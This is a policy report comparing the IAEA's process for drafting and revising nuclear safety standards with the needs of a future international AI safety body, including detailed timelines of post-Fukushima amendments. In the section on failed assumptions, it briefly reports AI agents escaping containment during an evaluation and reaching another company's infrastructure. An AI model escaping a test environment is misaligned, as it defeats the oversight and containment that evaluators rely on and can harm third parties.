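# Keeping international AI safety standards current: lessons from the IAEA and other ways of updating technical rules

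## What an international safety standard is and how it goes out of date

An international safety standard is a text in which countries agree on what governments and operators must or should do to keep a hazardous technology safe. Nuclear energy has one of the oldest sets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, published its first standard in 1958, a year after it was founded. It covered the safe handling of radioisotopes. *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Nikolaki, 2025) counts 133 published standards, about a fifth of them under revision.

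An IAEA safety standard can take up to five years to go from first proposal to final endorsement, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*. The agency says it takes this long to ensure quality, consistency and consensus. General-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, changes within months. A body that set safety standards for the most capable of these, called frontier models, and reviewed whether countries or developers met them would need a faster way to revise its standards.

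The IAEA's safety standards are separate from its better-known work on weapons and come under a different paragraph of its statute. The standards deal with accidents and radiation exposure in peaceful uses of nuclear technology. In the weapons work, called safeguards, inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to military use. Politicians who invoke the IAEA when they discuss AI often have weapons in mind, as the AFP headline *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) suggests.

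### Three tiers and the bodies that approve them

The IAEA sorts its safety standards into three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, is a single short publication from 2006 that sets out one objective and ten principles. The IAEA's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* gives the objective as "to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of ionizing radiation". Principle 8 makes "defence in depth" the primary means of preventing accidents, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not by itself release radiation.

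The Safety Requirements sit below these and use the word "shall". *IAEA Specific Safety Requirements SSR-2/1(Rev.1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (Poghosyan, 2025) covers the volume on reactor design. Requirement 7 of that volume makes the principle an obligation by stating that a plant's design shall incorporate defence in depth and that the levels of defence shall be independent of one another as far as is practicable. An operator may not run the plant with one level missing on the grounds that the others remain.

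Safety Guides, the third and largest tier, use "should". One example is the IAEA's 2020 guide for countries starting to build reactors, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*. A guide recommends ways of meeting the requirements, but a country or operator may take equivalent measures instead. An outdated guide does less harm when its users can depart from it for good reason.

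The IAEA's staff, called the secretariat, draft each standard with outside experts. Five committees then review the draft, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, radioactive waste, transport, and emergency preparedness and response. Member states may nominate experts to these committees and comment on drafts. The Commission on Safety Standards, made up of senior government officials appointed by the agency's Director General, oversees the whole programme and endorses every standard. The Board of Governors, made up of a selection of member states, then approves the Fundamentals and the Requirements, while the Director General issues the Guides on his own authority.

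The committees work by consensus, but the IAEA statute lets the Board settle such a question by a majority of the governors present and voting. The need for general agreement therefore falls mostly on the experts, well before a text reaches the governors. Consensus was once easier to reach. Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, recalls that the agency's leadership at first chose a limited number of committee members strictly for technical competence, and later invited all member states to nominate members so that more states would adhere to the standards. By 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members and the others about 35 each. Tonhauser, who then headed the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, does not say whether the wider membership slowed the work, but it seems unlikely to have sped it up.

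### Why the standards are mostly non-binding

The IAEA's statute leaves states responsible for regulating nuclear safety. The agency must apply its standards to its own operations and to operations it assists, for instance by supplying materials or services. It may apply them to other operations only at the request of a state or of the parties to an agreement.

States nevertheless use the IAEA's safety standards a great deal. Poghosyan notes that several have adopted the reactor design requirements as national regulation. In *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, the British nuclear regulator, ONR, describes using the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its own assessment principles. Some standards also become binding through other bodies' rules. The IAEA's transport regulations supply the content of United Nations recommendations on dangerous goods and of the rules for carriage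 by air, sea, road and rail, so states have accepted as law a good part of an IAEA rulebook that they would not have accepted directly.

Tonhauser argues that non-binding texts sometimes do better than treaties. He cites a code of conduct on radioactive sources, to which 94 states had made a political commitment by 2009, six years after its adoption. Over the same period, only 10 states consented to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety. This comparison favors the code, because the convention dates from 1994 and states with a strong interest in it had nine years to join before his count begins. The rest of the record better supports his more modest point that states will often follow a technical text without a legal duty to do so.

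Much of the equipment in service can remain out of date after a standard is revised. Many of the standards apply primarily to new facilities, and each state decides how far a plant built to an earlier standard must meet the new one.

### Review missions

Review missions give a non-binding standard much of its practical force. On these visits, foreign experts compare a country's or an operator's practice with the standards and report on it. The IAEA runs several kinds, all at the host's request.

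One kind of review, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)*, looks at governments. The host state first assesses itself using the agency's method and software. A team drawn from other member states then evaluates the host's laws and regulator against the agency's standards. The agency encourages the host to invite a follow-up mission within four years. A team that spent 12 days in South Korea in November 2024 praised the regulator's independence and encouraged the country to bring its regulatory framework further into line with the standards (IAEA, 2024).

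The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes another kind of review, a three-week mission to a power plant. The reviewers, most of them from other nuclear plants, interview staff, read documents and watch the work. They may issue a recommendation (an improvement the plant should make), a suggestion (an opportunity to do better) or a note of good practice. The agency says explicitly that these missions are not regulatory inspections. Three or four of the team return about 18 months later. By then, according to the agency's figures, plants have carried out or made satisfactory progress on over 95 per cent of the recommendations and suggestions. That rate is high, but the hosts are volunteers, and members of the team that gave the advice also grade the progress.

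In both kinds of mission, reviewers judge a country against the standards. If the standards are out of date, a country can pass its review and still be unsafe in a way they don't cover.

### The position in AI

As of December 2026 no international body does this for AI. Several do a part of it:

- The network of national AI safety institutes brings together government bodies that test AI models, so that they can compare their methods.
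- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence for governments and does not write rules.
- The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, writes voluntary standards, including one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which is binding but regional.

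The AI Office is closest to the model in its powers, and the ISO/IEC committee is closest in what it produces. Neither sends international teams to review a country's or a developer's practice against an agreed global text. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators verify compliance, though the boundaries between these roles are still unsettled.

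Political leaders' requests in late 2026 are further evidence of the gap. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year, with credible independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, relaying a Politico report). The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance is due in May 2027. Whoever designs such a body can still choose its revision procedure, which is much easier than changing one that member states are used to.

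### Four ways of going out of date

A standard goes out of date when its tests, numbers, assumptions or scope no longer serve their purpose. Age by itself is a poor guide, as the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals date from 2006 and are still in use.

A safety standard can go out of date when its tests no longer distinguish safer systems from less safe ones. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects published in 2020, separated strong language models from weak ones until the leading models all scored near the top. A safety test that every model passes, or every model fails, is just as uninformative. The closest nuclear example is in transport. Casks for highly radioactive material had to survive a nine-metre drop and a fire, but these tests could not show which casks would survive an air crash. In 1996 the IAEA added a class of package with a far harder impact test for large quantities sent by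 air. The parallel is loose, because AI models get better at their tests from year to year and casks do not.

A safety standard can go out of date when its threshold no longer matches the hazard. For decades, the annual dose limit for the lens of a radiation worker's eye was 150 millisieverts. Evidence then grew that cataracts form at much lower doses, and in 2011 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body whose recommendations the IAEA takes into account, cut the limit to an average of 20. The EU's AI Act also uses a threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. As developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

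A safety standard can go out of date when one of its assumptions fails. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. According to Poghosyan, the revised design requirements call for margins against natural hazards more severe than those the designers selected, at least for the equipment that is the last defence against a large radioactive release in an accident. Testers of AI models have assumed that the test environment will contain the system being tested. Biometric Update reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. A test procedure that assumes containment can therefore itself be dangerous.

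**A standard can go out of date when its scope omits a new kind of system.** The IAEA wrote its reactor design requirements mainly for large water-cooled plants. In 2022 its staff proposed a new guide on demonstrating the safety of innovative designs, and the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) cites states' growing interest in small modular reactors as background. In AI, the new kind of system is the agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. An agent's risk depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model, so a standard that covers only the model misses much of the risk.

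These four problems need different repairs. Replacing a test or a number can be a small job, but correcting a failed assumption may mean changing many pages, and filling a gap in scope may require a new document. The IAEA's tiers do not match these differences, and some of the material likely to go out of date is outside the Guides. The dose limits, for example, are in a volume of Safety Requirements, so a change to one number has to go to the Board of Governors.

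### Three remedies and what speed costs

There are three main proposals for keeping a text current between full revisions. An **interim update** is a short publication, issued between full editions, that reports what has changed, including new evidence, without altering the standard itself. A **living document** is a text that its authors keep open for revision under stated rules, with numbered versions and no fixed end date. A **delegated technical annex** is a detailed part of an agreement that a smaller body can change by a quicker procedure than the main text requires.

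Two delays affect how current a standard is. The preparation lag is the time between the latest evidence a text takes into account and its publication, and the revision interval is the time between editions. An organisation can shorten one without shortening the other. For example, a yearly report with a preparation lag of ten months is updated often, but each edition leaves out the ten months of evidence before its publication.

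All three remedies raise the questions of which parts of a standard must change quickly, who may change them, and what is lost by changing them quickly. The IAEA has a partial answer to the first. In the long-term plan that the Commission on Safety Standards approved in May 2025, the IAEA (2025) expects the Fundamentals to remain stable and the overarching requirements to remain largely stable, because states copy them into national regulations. It also wants knowledge of a new topic to reach a certain maturity before anyone starts on a Safety Guide, and suggests a Safety Report, which is not a standard, in the meantime. Applying that rule strictly to frontier AI might mean never writing a guide.

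Updating a standard faster makes it harder to achieve what the slow procedure is for. Fewer experts see each draft, there is less time to check it against related standards, and states that had no part in a change have less reason to adopt it. Frequent changes also complicate reviews. A plant and the IAEA agree the scope of an operational safety mission about a year before it takes place, and the follow-up comes 18 months after it, so a single review lasts about two and a half years. If the standard changes several times in that period, the returning team has to decide which version to measure the plant against.

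## The IAEA's drafting procedure and its minimum times

The IAEA's staff prepare safety standards by following a manual called *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (internal code SPESS B), whose version 3.2 took effect on 31 March 2020. It divides the work into 14 steps and gives a minimum time for each. The minimum times add up to 31.5 months for a volume of Safety Requirements and 28 months for a Safety Guide, and only two of those months are for writing the draft.

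The IAEA follows the same steps in drafting standards on every subject. According to IAEA lecture slides (2024), staff in different areas of safety followed different procedures until the agency presented a new one to its Board in August 1995. A common procedure makes it easier to keep the standards consistent with one another, but also gives a fast-moving subject the same timetable as a slow one.

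### From proposal to publication

In the first four steps, the agency decides whether to start. The staff member responsible for the standard, called the technical officer, writes a document preparation profile, a proposal explaining why the text is necessary, what it will cover and which committees should review it. This takes at least one month. An internal committee then checks the profile, which takes at least two weeks. Approval by the review committees takes at least three months, and approval by the Commission on Safety Standards takes at least another two and a half. The IAEA's profile for a full revision of its reactor design requirements, which reached the fourth step in January 2026, lists all five safety committees and the nuclear security guidance committee as reviewers.

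Drafting is the fifth step and takes two to 12 months. The technical officer writes the text with outside experts, some of whom committee members may propose. If the officer finds that the scope or objective must change, a revised profile goes back through steps 2 to 4, which take at least six months. Under this procedure, a team drafting a standard for AI models would be delayed by at least six months if it decided halfway through to cover agents as well.

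The internal committee then takes one month to review the draft, and the review committees take three months to decide whether it is ready to go to governments. In step 8, the secretariat sends every member state a diplomatic note in six languages, and governments have 120 days to comment. This step takes five to seven months because staff also have to prepare, clear and translate the note.

The technical officer next answers the comments in a table and revises the draft, which takes a month. A second internal review, including a close check by an in-house editor called the standards specialist, takes two months, and a second review by the committees takes another two. Editing and the Commission's endorsement take four months. Safety Requirements, but not Guides, also go to the Board of Governors, which takes three and a half months. Publication takes one more month.

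| Steps | Work | Minimum time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Staff write a proposal; committees and the Commission approve it | 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 2.5 = 7 |
| 5 | Staff and outside experts write the draft | 2 (up to 12) |
| 6–7 | Staff and committees review the draft | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 8 | Member states comment | 5 (up to 7) |
| 9–11 | Staff revise the draft; staff and committees review it again | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
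| 12 | Editors prepare the text and the Commission endorses it | 4 |
| 13 | The Board approves it (Requirements, not Guides) | 3.5 |
| 14 | The agency publishes it | 1 |
| **Total** | **Requirements / Guide** | **31.5 / 28** |

These totals are low even as minimums. The IAEA gives the two-month drafting time specifically for an addendum, which changes part of one or more standards. With a year of drafting and seven months of consultation, the totals rise to 43.5 months for Requirements and 40 for a Guide. The count also begins only after staff have reviewed the old edition and collected feedback on it, so it excludes the time it took to notice the problem. The figures are also rough. The manual lists "4 months" for step 12, but its breakdown of that step adds up to four and a half.

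The order of the steps affects how old the evidence in a new standard will be. Member states are supposed to make all their comments during the consultation in step 8. When the committees see the draft again, the IAEA expects them to discuss only how the officer dealt with those comments, and it expects no new technical comments from the Commission. The steps after the consultation take at least 10 months for a Guide and 13.5 for Requirements. If nobody uses the consultation to bring in newer evidence, the text will reflect the evidence available when drafting ended, at least 19 months before publication for a Guide and 22.5 for Requirements. A Guide that met every minimum would therefore have a preparation lag of 10 to 19 months.

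### What the waiting is for

The IAEA lists the "value added" at each step, which for the member states' consultation is "international consensus building". The agency expects each government to consult interested parties at home and send back a single synthesis of their views. That is hard to do in a few weeks, particularly for a country with a small regulator. If a government's comment conflicts with an observer organisation's, the government's takes precedence.

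States also have seven chances to object to a volume of Safety Requirements. Their representatives consider it in the committees at steps 3, 7 and 11, in the Commission at steps 4 and 12, in the consultation, and at the Board. A government would then find it awkward to claim that others had imposed the text on it. That probably helps a good deal, since the IAEA cannot compel most states to apply its standards. The manual contains no evidence on whether seven occasions are needed to achieve this.

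Notice periods before meetings account for about 10 of the 31.5 months, because the technical officer has to submit papers two months before the committees or the Commission meet, and this happens five times. During each period, committee members read the draft and send comments three weeks before the meeting, and the officer posts a revised version a week before it. But much of this timetable exists because officials from many countries meet in Vienna only occasionally. An AI body with full-time reviewers could allow the same time for reading with less waiting.

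The diplomatic note goes out in six languages, but staff send the draft itself for translation into the official languages only before the Board considers it. They allow just two months for this translation.

Reviewers spend much of the internal reviews checking for consistency. The standards specialist compares each draft with the agency's glossary and policies and with the technical standards of bodies such as the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Committee members check that safety measures do not weaken security and that security measures do not weaken safety. For example, a door locked against intruders can also trap workers inside. The specialist's duties also include rewriting or deleting statements likely to harm the IAEA politically or financially. Consistency checks matter more as a collection of standards grows, so a new AI body with only three or four standards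 could begin with a lighter check than the IAEA's.

Other international organisations, such as the World Health Organization or the International Labour Organization, may co-sponsor a standard. The IAEA then invites them to the drafting meetings and must obtain their written agreement before publishing the text with their logos. The manual has no separate minimum time for obtaining this agreement.

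### Addenda

The IAEA has a shortcut for small changes, called an addendum. Only the added or changed part is open to review, so reviewers don't have to reread hundreds of pages and can't reopen arguments settled in the last edition. Staff may present the changes as a table. One addendum can amend several standards with a single round of review and approval.

An addendum does much less to shorten the timetable. It needs an approved proposal like any other project, and from step 6 to step 13 the IAEA treats it as it would a new publication. It goes twice to all the committees assigned to it, and to member states for 120 days. Using an addendum to change a single dose limit in a volume of Safety Requirements would take at least 31.5 months: seven to approve the proposal, two to draft the change, and 22.5 for review, endorsement and publication. A full revision with a year of drafting would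 take 10 months longer.

Moving material to a lower tier saves even less time. A Guide does not go to the Board, which saves three and a half months, but it otherwise follows the same procedure as a volume of Requirements. The IAEA's tiers differ greatly in how strictly they bind users, but the agency can change the lower tier only slightly faster. An AI body that copied the tiers so that it could update its detailed guidance quickly would also need to give the lower tier a shorter procedure.

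The agency can edit a draft before or after the Commission endorses it. If the edited text is not ready when the Commission meets, the Commission may endorse the unedited draft and approve the final wording later by a tacit procedure. This procedure covers an editor's changes to an endorsed text, whereas treaty bodies have used tacit acceptance for changes of substance.

### Minimum times and actual times

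The agency's own estimate of up to five years is much longer than these minimums, even though it covers only the period from the initial proposal to endorsement by the Commission and leaves out the Board and publication. On the manual's figures, that period takes at least 27 months, or 39 with the longest listed times for drafting and consultation. If a standard takes the full five years, the listed times therefore leave at least 21 months unexplained. The IAEA gave the five-year figure in an account of a 2014 meeting, before the current version of the manual, so the two may not match exactly.

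Some of the difference probably comes from the Commission's meeting schedule. The Commission meets only twice a year, so a draft that narrowly missed the May 2025 meeting would have waited about half a year, until December. Because the Commission considers each standard at both step 4 and step 12, narrowly missing a meeting both times could add roughly a year. Some of the difference may also come from rejected drafts. The committee can send a draft back for more work at each review, and after the first committee review the draft can return to the drafting stage.

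The manual sets out what staff should do and the minimum time it should take. It doesn't record how many drafts are sent back or how long a typical draft waits for an editor, so that information has to come from the histories of particular standards. The latest revision of the transport regulations took about four years, from November 2021 to December 2025, according to *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) by the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body. That period starts with the note that opened the review of the old edition, so it includes work that the manual's minimum times leave out.

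### The 2025 long-term plan

The Commission approved a long-term plan in May 2025 that asks the IAEA to look for ways to shorten each step and the process as a whole. All 26 of the Commission's member countries agreed to the plan, according to *Long-term strategy for IAEA safety standards adopted* (2025), a report from ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, whose director chairs the Commission.

Under the plan, the agency should decide whether to revise a standard based on the safety significance of the proposed changes or the pace of developments in the field, not the standard's age. This rule is sensible because it keeps experts from spending years on texts that still work when others need their attention. If a review finds that no revision is necessary, the agency should record that result. The Commission also wants the agency to systematically collect the themes that arise in review missions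 and use them when it revises standards. An AI body could learn a lot from its reviewers in this way, since they would be among the first to see a developer pass a test that no longer measured anything useful.

The IAEA's plan also proposes exploring lighter procedures for some revisions, including a "very limited scope revision" and a graded approach, in which the time taken should be proportional to the novelty, complexity and safety significance of the topic. This should speed up routine changes to nuclear standards, most of which cover mature technology, but it could slow down revisions to frontier AI standards. Nearly every topic in frontier AI is novel and complex, and many matter greatly for safety, so a body that followed the rule literally would begin its revisions promptly but use the slow procedure for most of them. The grading would also have to take urgency into account.

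The 14 steps do not apply to Safety Reports and the other publications that the plan suggests for immature topics. ENSI says the agency should make more use of these publications in rapidly evolving areas such as artificial intelligence. The drawback is that reviewers can recommend such a publication to their host but cannot hold the host to it as an agreed benchmark.

The plan has a good reason to keep the upper tiers stable, since states copy them into national regulations. With each new edition, those states must either amend their regulations or let them diverge from the international text. Frequent changes would make states more reluctant to copy the text. The Commission therefore wants requirements written at a high level and, as far as possible, in terms that fit many technologies, so that a new design does not automatically require a new edition.

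This argument is weaker for AI at present, because no state has yet based its law on the standards of a global AI review body. It would become stronger if such a body succeeded. The body should decide early which of its texts it wants states to copy, and leave out of those texts the numbers and tests most likely to change.

### The review of the procedure since 2025

Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025), gives the most specific account of what came next. It reports that in December 2025 the Commission supported proposals to replace the two stages of document review with one, to consolidate approval by the committees and member states, and to cut review periods from 120 days to 60. The Commission also supported using digital tools and AI to process documents, and agreed that the agency should review its standards every five years. The five-year cycle is consistent with the long-term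 plan, because a review may conclude that a standard needs no revision. However, this is one participant's report, and the Commission's support does not by itself change the manual. Spain's regulator, CSN (2025), describes the same meeting and mentions work on improving the process, but gives none of these figures.

Under the 2020 minimum times, each of the two review stages takes at least four months, including its internal review, so dropping either one would cut the minimum by four months. Halving the consultation would cut it by another two. With both changes, a Guide would take at least 22 months instead of 28, and a volume of Requirements at least 25.5 instead of 31.5.

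If the agency dropped the second review, the time between the end of the consultation and the publication of a Guide would fall from 10 months to six, so its evidence would be more recent. But the committees would no longer check how staff had handled governments' comments. Dropping the first review would keep that check, but it would also leave the 10 months unchanged, and governments would receive a rougher draft and have half as long to read it.

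Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. The transport committee discussed the efficiency of the process in November 2025, according to WNTI's *IAEA TRANSSC 51 Meeting Report Approved*. ENSI expected a first draft of the plan's roadmap at the Commission's spring 2026 meeting. CSN's report on that meeting (2026) mentions discussion of the plan but no new procedure. In September 2026, the EU told the Board it was still "looking forward to the implementation" of the plan, 16 months after its approval (*EU Statement on Agenda item 3*, 2026). The EU was also waiting for an IAEA technical document, outside the standards series, on the use of AI in nuclear installations.

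## Two revisions of the nuclear standards: after Fukushima and for new reactor designs

Since 2011 the IAEA's member states have twice asked it to update its reactor design standard. The first request followed the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, and the second came with the spread of small reactors and reactors cooled by something other than water. The agency finished the first revision in March 2016, five years after the accident, and plans to finish the second in 2031.

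Governments wanted both revisions, so the two cases show how long the IAEA takes to revise its standards once it has recognised a need. They don't show how often it fails to recognise one, or how long a routine revision takes. The second project is at an early stage, and most of its dates are only planned.

### A standard already out of date on publication

The volume on reactor design, SSR-2/1, was out of date when the IAEA published it in February 2012. It reflected experience only up to 2010, before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Publishing it was still sensible, because the edition it replaced dated from 2000.

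By then the agency's staff knew what many of the gaps were. Under an action plan of September 2011, the staff and the Commission on Safety Standards were to revise the relevant standards through the existing process, but "in a more efficient manner". The staff checked the standards against two reports from the Japanese government, the findings of an IAEA mission to Japan and a letter from the agency's safety advisory group. The IAEA's *Document Outline* (2012) contains the resulting table, which sets proposed changes beside the existing paragraphs. The table is dated 22 February 2012, the same month the agency published the new standard.

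In March 2012 the Commission agreed to prepare amendments to five volumes of Safety Requirements together, in a project numbered DS462. The volumes covered government and regulators, site selection, reactor design, reactor operation, and safety assessment. The agency used addenda and overlapped steps that normally follow one another. For example, an internal committee was to approve the draft in September 2012, a month before the Commission was to approve the proposal for it. The Board of Governors was to approve the amendments in December 2013, and the agency was to publish them by the end of March 2014, less than two years after the proposal. The 2020 manual's minimum times for the same work add up to 31.5 months.

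### Where the five years went

The plan fell behind schedule within a few months. The committees were due to review the draft in October or November 2012, but the draft the IAEA (2013) sent them is dated 15 April 2013, and they had until 24 May to comment. GRS (2024), a German nuclear safety organisation that lists the standards in force, gives 12 March 2016 as the publication date of the amended design standard. Three of the other four standards had come out on 29 February.

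The agency took 13 months after the accident to decide what to change and prepare the proposal. The draft took another 13 months to reach the committees' deadline, rather than the planned six or seven. The remaining steps to publication took nearly 34 months, about twice as long as planned.

Some of the early delay was probably worthwhile because it gave the drafters time to use more evidence. The first table used information available up to September 2011, and the staff meant to keep adding to it. The 2013 draft also draws on Japanese inquiries, European and American reviews, and a special meeting in August 2012 of the countries that belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But if nobody added newer evidence during the later steps, the amended standard still had a preparation lag of about three and a half years.

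The longer delay after the committees' review is harder to explain because these dates do not separate consultation from endorsement and editing. One possible cause is that the agency had to keep the five standards consistent with one another. Several draft paragraphs on emergencies also had a note to insert a reference to a new standard on emergency preparedness, which, according to GRS, the agency did not publish until November 2015. Waiting for that standard would have kept the references consistent, but would also have delayed changes to backup power that had little to do with it.

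The Fukushima amendments had political backing, a narrow text and a head start on drafting, but still took 47 months from proposal to publication. This suggests that the agency's general estimate of up to five years is realistic, and that permission to be "more efficient" saves little time when the same bodies must still approve the text in the same order.

### What the amendments changed

One group of changes concerned hazards worse than the designers had planned for. The February 2012 table included a proposal that a plant should have no "cliff-edge effect" just beyond its design limits. Such an effect occurs when a slightly worse event has far worse consequences, as when a wave a little higher than a sea wall floods all the generators behind it. The idea remained in the final edition as the requirement for margins that Poghosyan describes.

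Another change dealt with long power cuts. Workers at Fukushima had struggled to connect power-supply trucks to the flooded plant. The 2012 table proposed backup power that could keep the reactor core and spent fuel pools cool through "several days of blackout". By April 2013 this had become a requirement for connection points that would let a plant use alternative or mobile power sources during a prolonged loss of supply. The later wording no longer mentions several days, which makes it harder for a reviewer to check but less likely to go out of date if a future accident lasts longer than Fukushima.

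The rule on sites with several reactors changed more than once. The 2012 edition let reactors share safety systems where this made them safer. The 2013 draft allowed sharing only where it would make the reactors safer in accident conditions. The 2016 edition requires each reactor to have its own safety systems. This last change came after the committees had their first draft, so at least some of the remaining 34 months went into changing the substance of the standard. A shorter procedure might have produced the weaker rule in the 2013 draft.

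The amendments to the siting standard partly corrected its scope. The standard had referred throughout to "proposed" sites, which suggested that a site needed no further assessment once a plant was built. The 2012 table called for existing sites to be covered too, and the 2013 draft added that a site could be "no longer suitable". The draft also called for periodic re-evaluation of a site's hazards in light of new information. Covering existing sites took very few words but was probably among the most useful changes, because estimates of the tsunami hazard at Fukushima Daiichi had risen since the plant was built.

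### Regulators who did not wait

National regulators acted much sooner. EU leaders called for "stress tests" of the Union's reactors the month of the accident. From June 2011, operators reassessed how their plants would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods, long power cuts and the loss of cooling. Regulators reported on the results, and teams from other countries had finished reviewing those reports by April 2012, when the IAEA was still writing its proposal.

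In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force reported in July 2011, and the NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012, a year after the accident. One required every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool through a long loss of power at all its reactors at once. Another required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools, and a third required stronger vents on boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima or of a related type. Japan introduced new rules in July 2013.

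Much of the IAEA's text came from this national work. The 2013 draft lists, beside many of its proposed changes, the reports that prompted them, including those of the NRC task force, the British regulator and the European regulators' group that ran the stress tests. In this case, the IAEA mostly collected and generalised what the best-equipped regulators had already concluded.

The late standard probably mattered little for countries with large nuclear programmes. The first two NRC orders required plants to comply by the end of 2016 at the latest, so American operators were already installing equipment when the IAEA published its amendments. The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* does not require existing plants to meet every requirement. The IAEA expects operators to compare an older design with the current standard, for instance in a periodic safety review, and to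 look for reasonable improvements.

The delay mattered more for countries with less experience. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus began building their first power reactors in 2012 and 2013, between the two editions. They could use their suppliers' reviews of the accident, which limits the harm, but a newcomer that relies on its supplier for safety lessons has lost much of the benefit of an independent standard. The delay also left review missions working from the old standards. The IAEA partly solved this by adding a separate part on the lessons of Fukushima to its reviews of regulators. It did so long before the amended standards came out, because changing the reviewers' questions was quicker than changing the standards.

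A five-year delay would probably do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. Most of the world's reactors were in countries whose regulators had the staff to work out the lessons of Fukushima and the legal power to order changes. Few governments have either for frontier AI, so an international body that waited for national regulators to act first might have few national rules to draw on.

### Reactors that the standard did not cover

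When new technology makes a standard outdated, the date is harder to establish because there is no accident to count from. The IAEA recognised a need for new guidance early. GRS's *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025) lists a planned guide on small, transportable and floating nuclear plants, which the IAEA put on hold. The guide's project number, DS435, is lower than that of the Fukushima amendments, so the IAEA had probably listed the project by 2012.

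The design standard was mainly for water-cooled plants, but the 2016 edition allows users to apply it to other types "with judgement". This lets the standard cover new designs, but leaves each designer and regulator to decide how its requirements apply to them. Even the definitions may not fit a new design. The 2013 draft of the Fukushima amendments equates a severe accident with melting of the reactor core, but in some molten salt reactors the fuel is liquid in normal operation, so melting can't be the sign of an accident.

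The agency first dealt with this outside the safety standards. In 2020 it published a technical document on how the design requirements apply to two kinds of small reactor, water-cooled and gas-cooled. For Safety Report 123, published in 2023, more than 150 experts reviewed over 90 standards to see how well they fitted small and non-water-cooled reactors. According to the IAEA, the report found gaps across the whole life of a plant, from choosing a site to decommissioning. It also found that the standards on safety assessment generally apply to the new designs, though some need more detail. The two publications gave regulators something to use in the meantime, but neither changed the requirements.

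### A guide to proving that something new is safe

The agency's next project, DS537, is the Safety Guide on innovative designs. Staff were revising the proposal for it in May 2022. Member states had until 1 August 2025 to comment on the draft, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*. In March 2026 staff were still answering those comments, according to an IAEA list of projects. The project had by then lasted almost four years, although the minimum for an entire guide is 28 months. The remaining steps take at least nine months, so the guide is unlikely to appear before the end of 2026.

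The design standard already has a rule for unproven technology, which the IAEA's *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants* quotes. A designer has to show that a new feature is safe through research, performance tests with specific acceptance criteria, or experience from other uses. The operator then has to test it as far as practicable before use and monitor it afterwards. The draft guide advises on what to do when evidence of safety is limited. For example, a designer may have no operating experience, or no computer model validated for the new coolant. The guide recommends that designers first identify these gaps and then decide how to manage each one.

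The draft guide counts a technology as innovative if proven engineering practice for it is not fully defined, or if applying the existing standards to it requires judgement. A technology can therefore stop being innovative as experience with it grows, without anyone having to revise a list. The guide also covers new equipment in existing plants, and a few paragraphs concern AI systems used in nuclear plants.

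Requirements of this kind go out of date slowly because they specify how to prove safety and leave the design open. An AI body could write some of its upper-tier text the same way, requiring developers to state what they claim about a model's safety, test the claim against criteria fixed in advance, and keep monitoring the model after release. That text would stay current longer than any list of benchmarks, but much of the difficulty would move into the guidance. Nuclear engineers can test a pump or a fuel pellet on its own and predict a good deal from physics. AI researchers agree much less on what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe, so countries could interpret a requirement to "demonstrate safety" very differently until detailed guidance was written.

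### The full revision of the design standard

The IAEA is also planning a full revision (DS562) of SSR-2/1. The plan would extend the standard to all civil reactors that produce power, including gas-cooled, liquid-metal and molten salt designs, transportable plants and reactors that propel merchant ships. It would exclude reactors for aircraft and outer space.

Drafters will sort the existing 82 requirements according to how far each depends on the type of reactor:

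- If a requirement already applies to every type, they will leave it unchanged.
- If it nearly does, they will adjust the wording.
- If it applies only to land-based, water-cooled reactors, they will keep it and write equivalent or additional requirements for other types. Where they can, they will split it into a general statement and a specific one.

The requirement for defence in depth should need little or no change, since any reactor can have several layers of protection. Rules about the water level in a spent fuel pool cannot apply to every reactor, because some designs have no such pool. The agency expects the first 42 requirements, on management and general design, to remain mostly general. The other 40 concern particular systems, such as cooling and emergency power, and the drafters will divide them between a section for all reactors and a new section for specific reactor characteristics.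 They will keep the current numbering as far as possible, which helps states that have copied the requirements into their own rules.

Separating general principles from technology-specific detail would suit AI standards well. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities before release could apply to many kinds of system, but a chatbot and an agent with access to a company's network would need different tests. In the IAEA's case, the separation makes the text clearer and an addendum easier to write, but it doesn't speed up approval, because the new section will be part of the same volume of Safety Requirements. If a new coolant calls for one more paragraph there in 2035, the amendment will still have to go through the full procedure, including the Board.

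The planned dates show how much slower this project is than the one after Fukushima:

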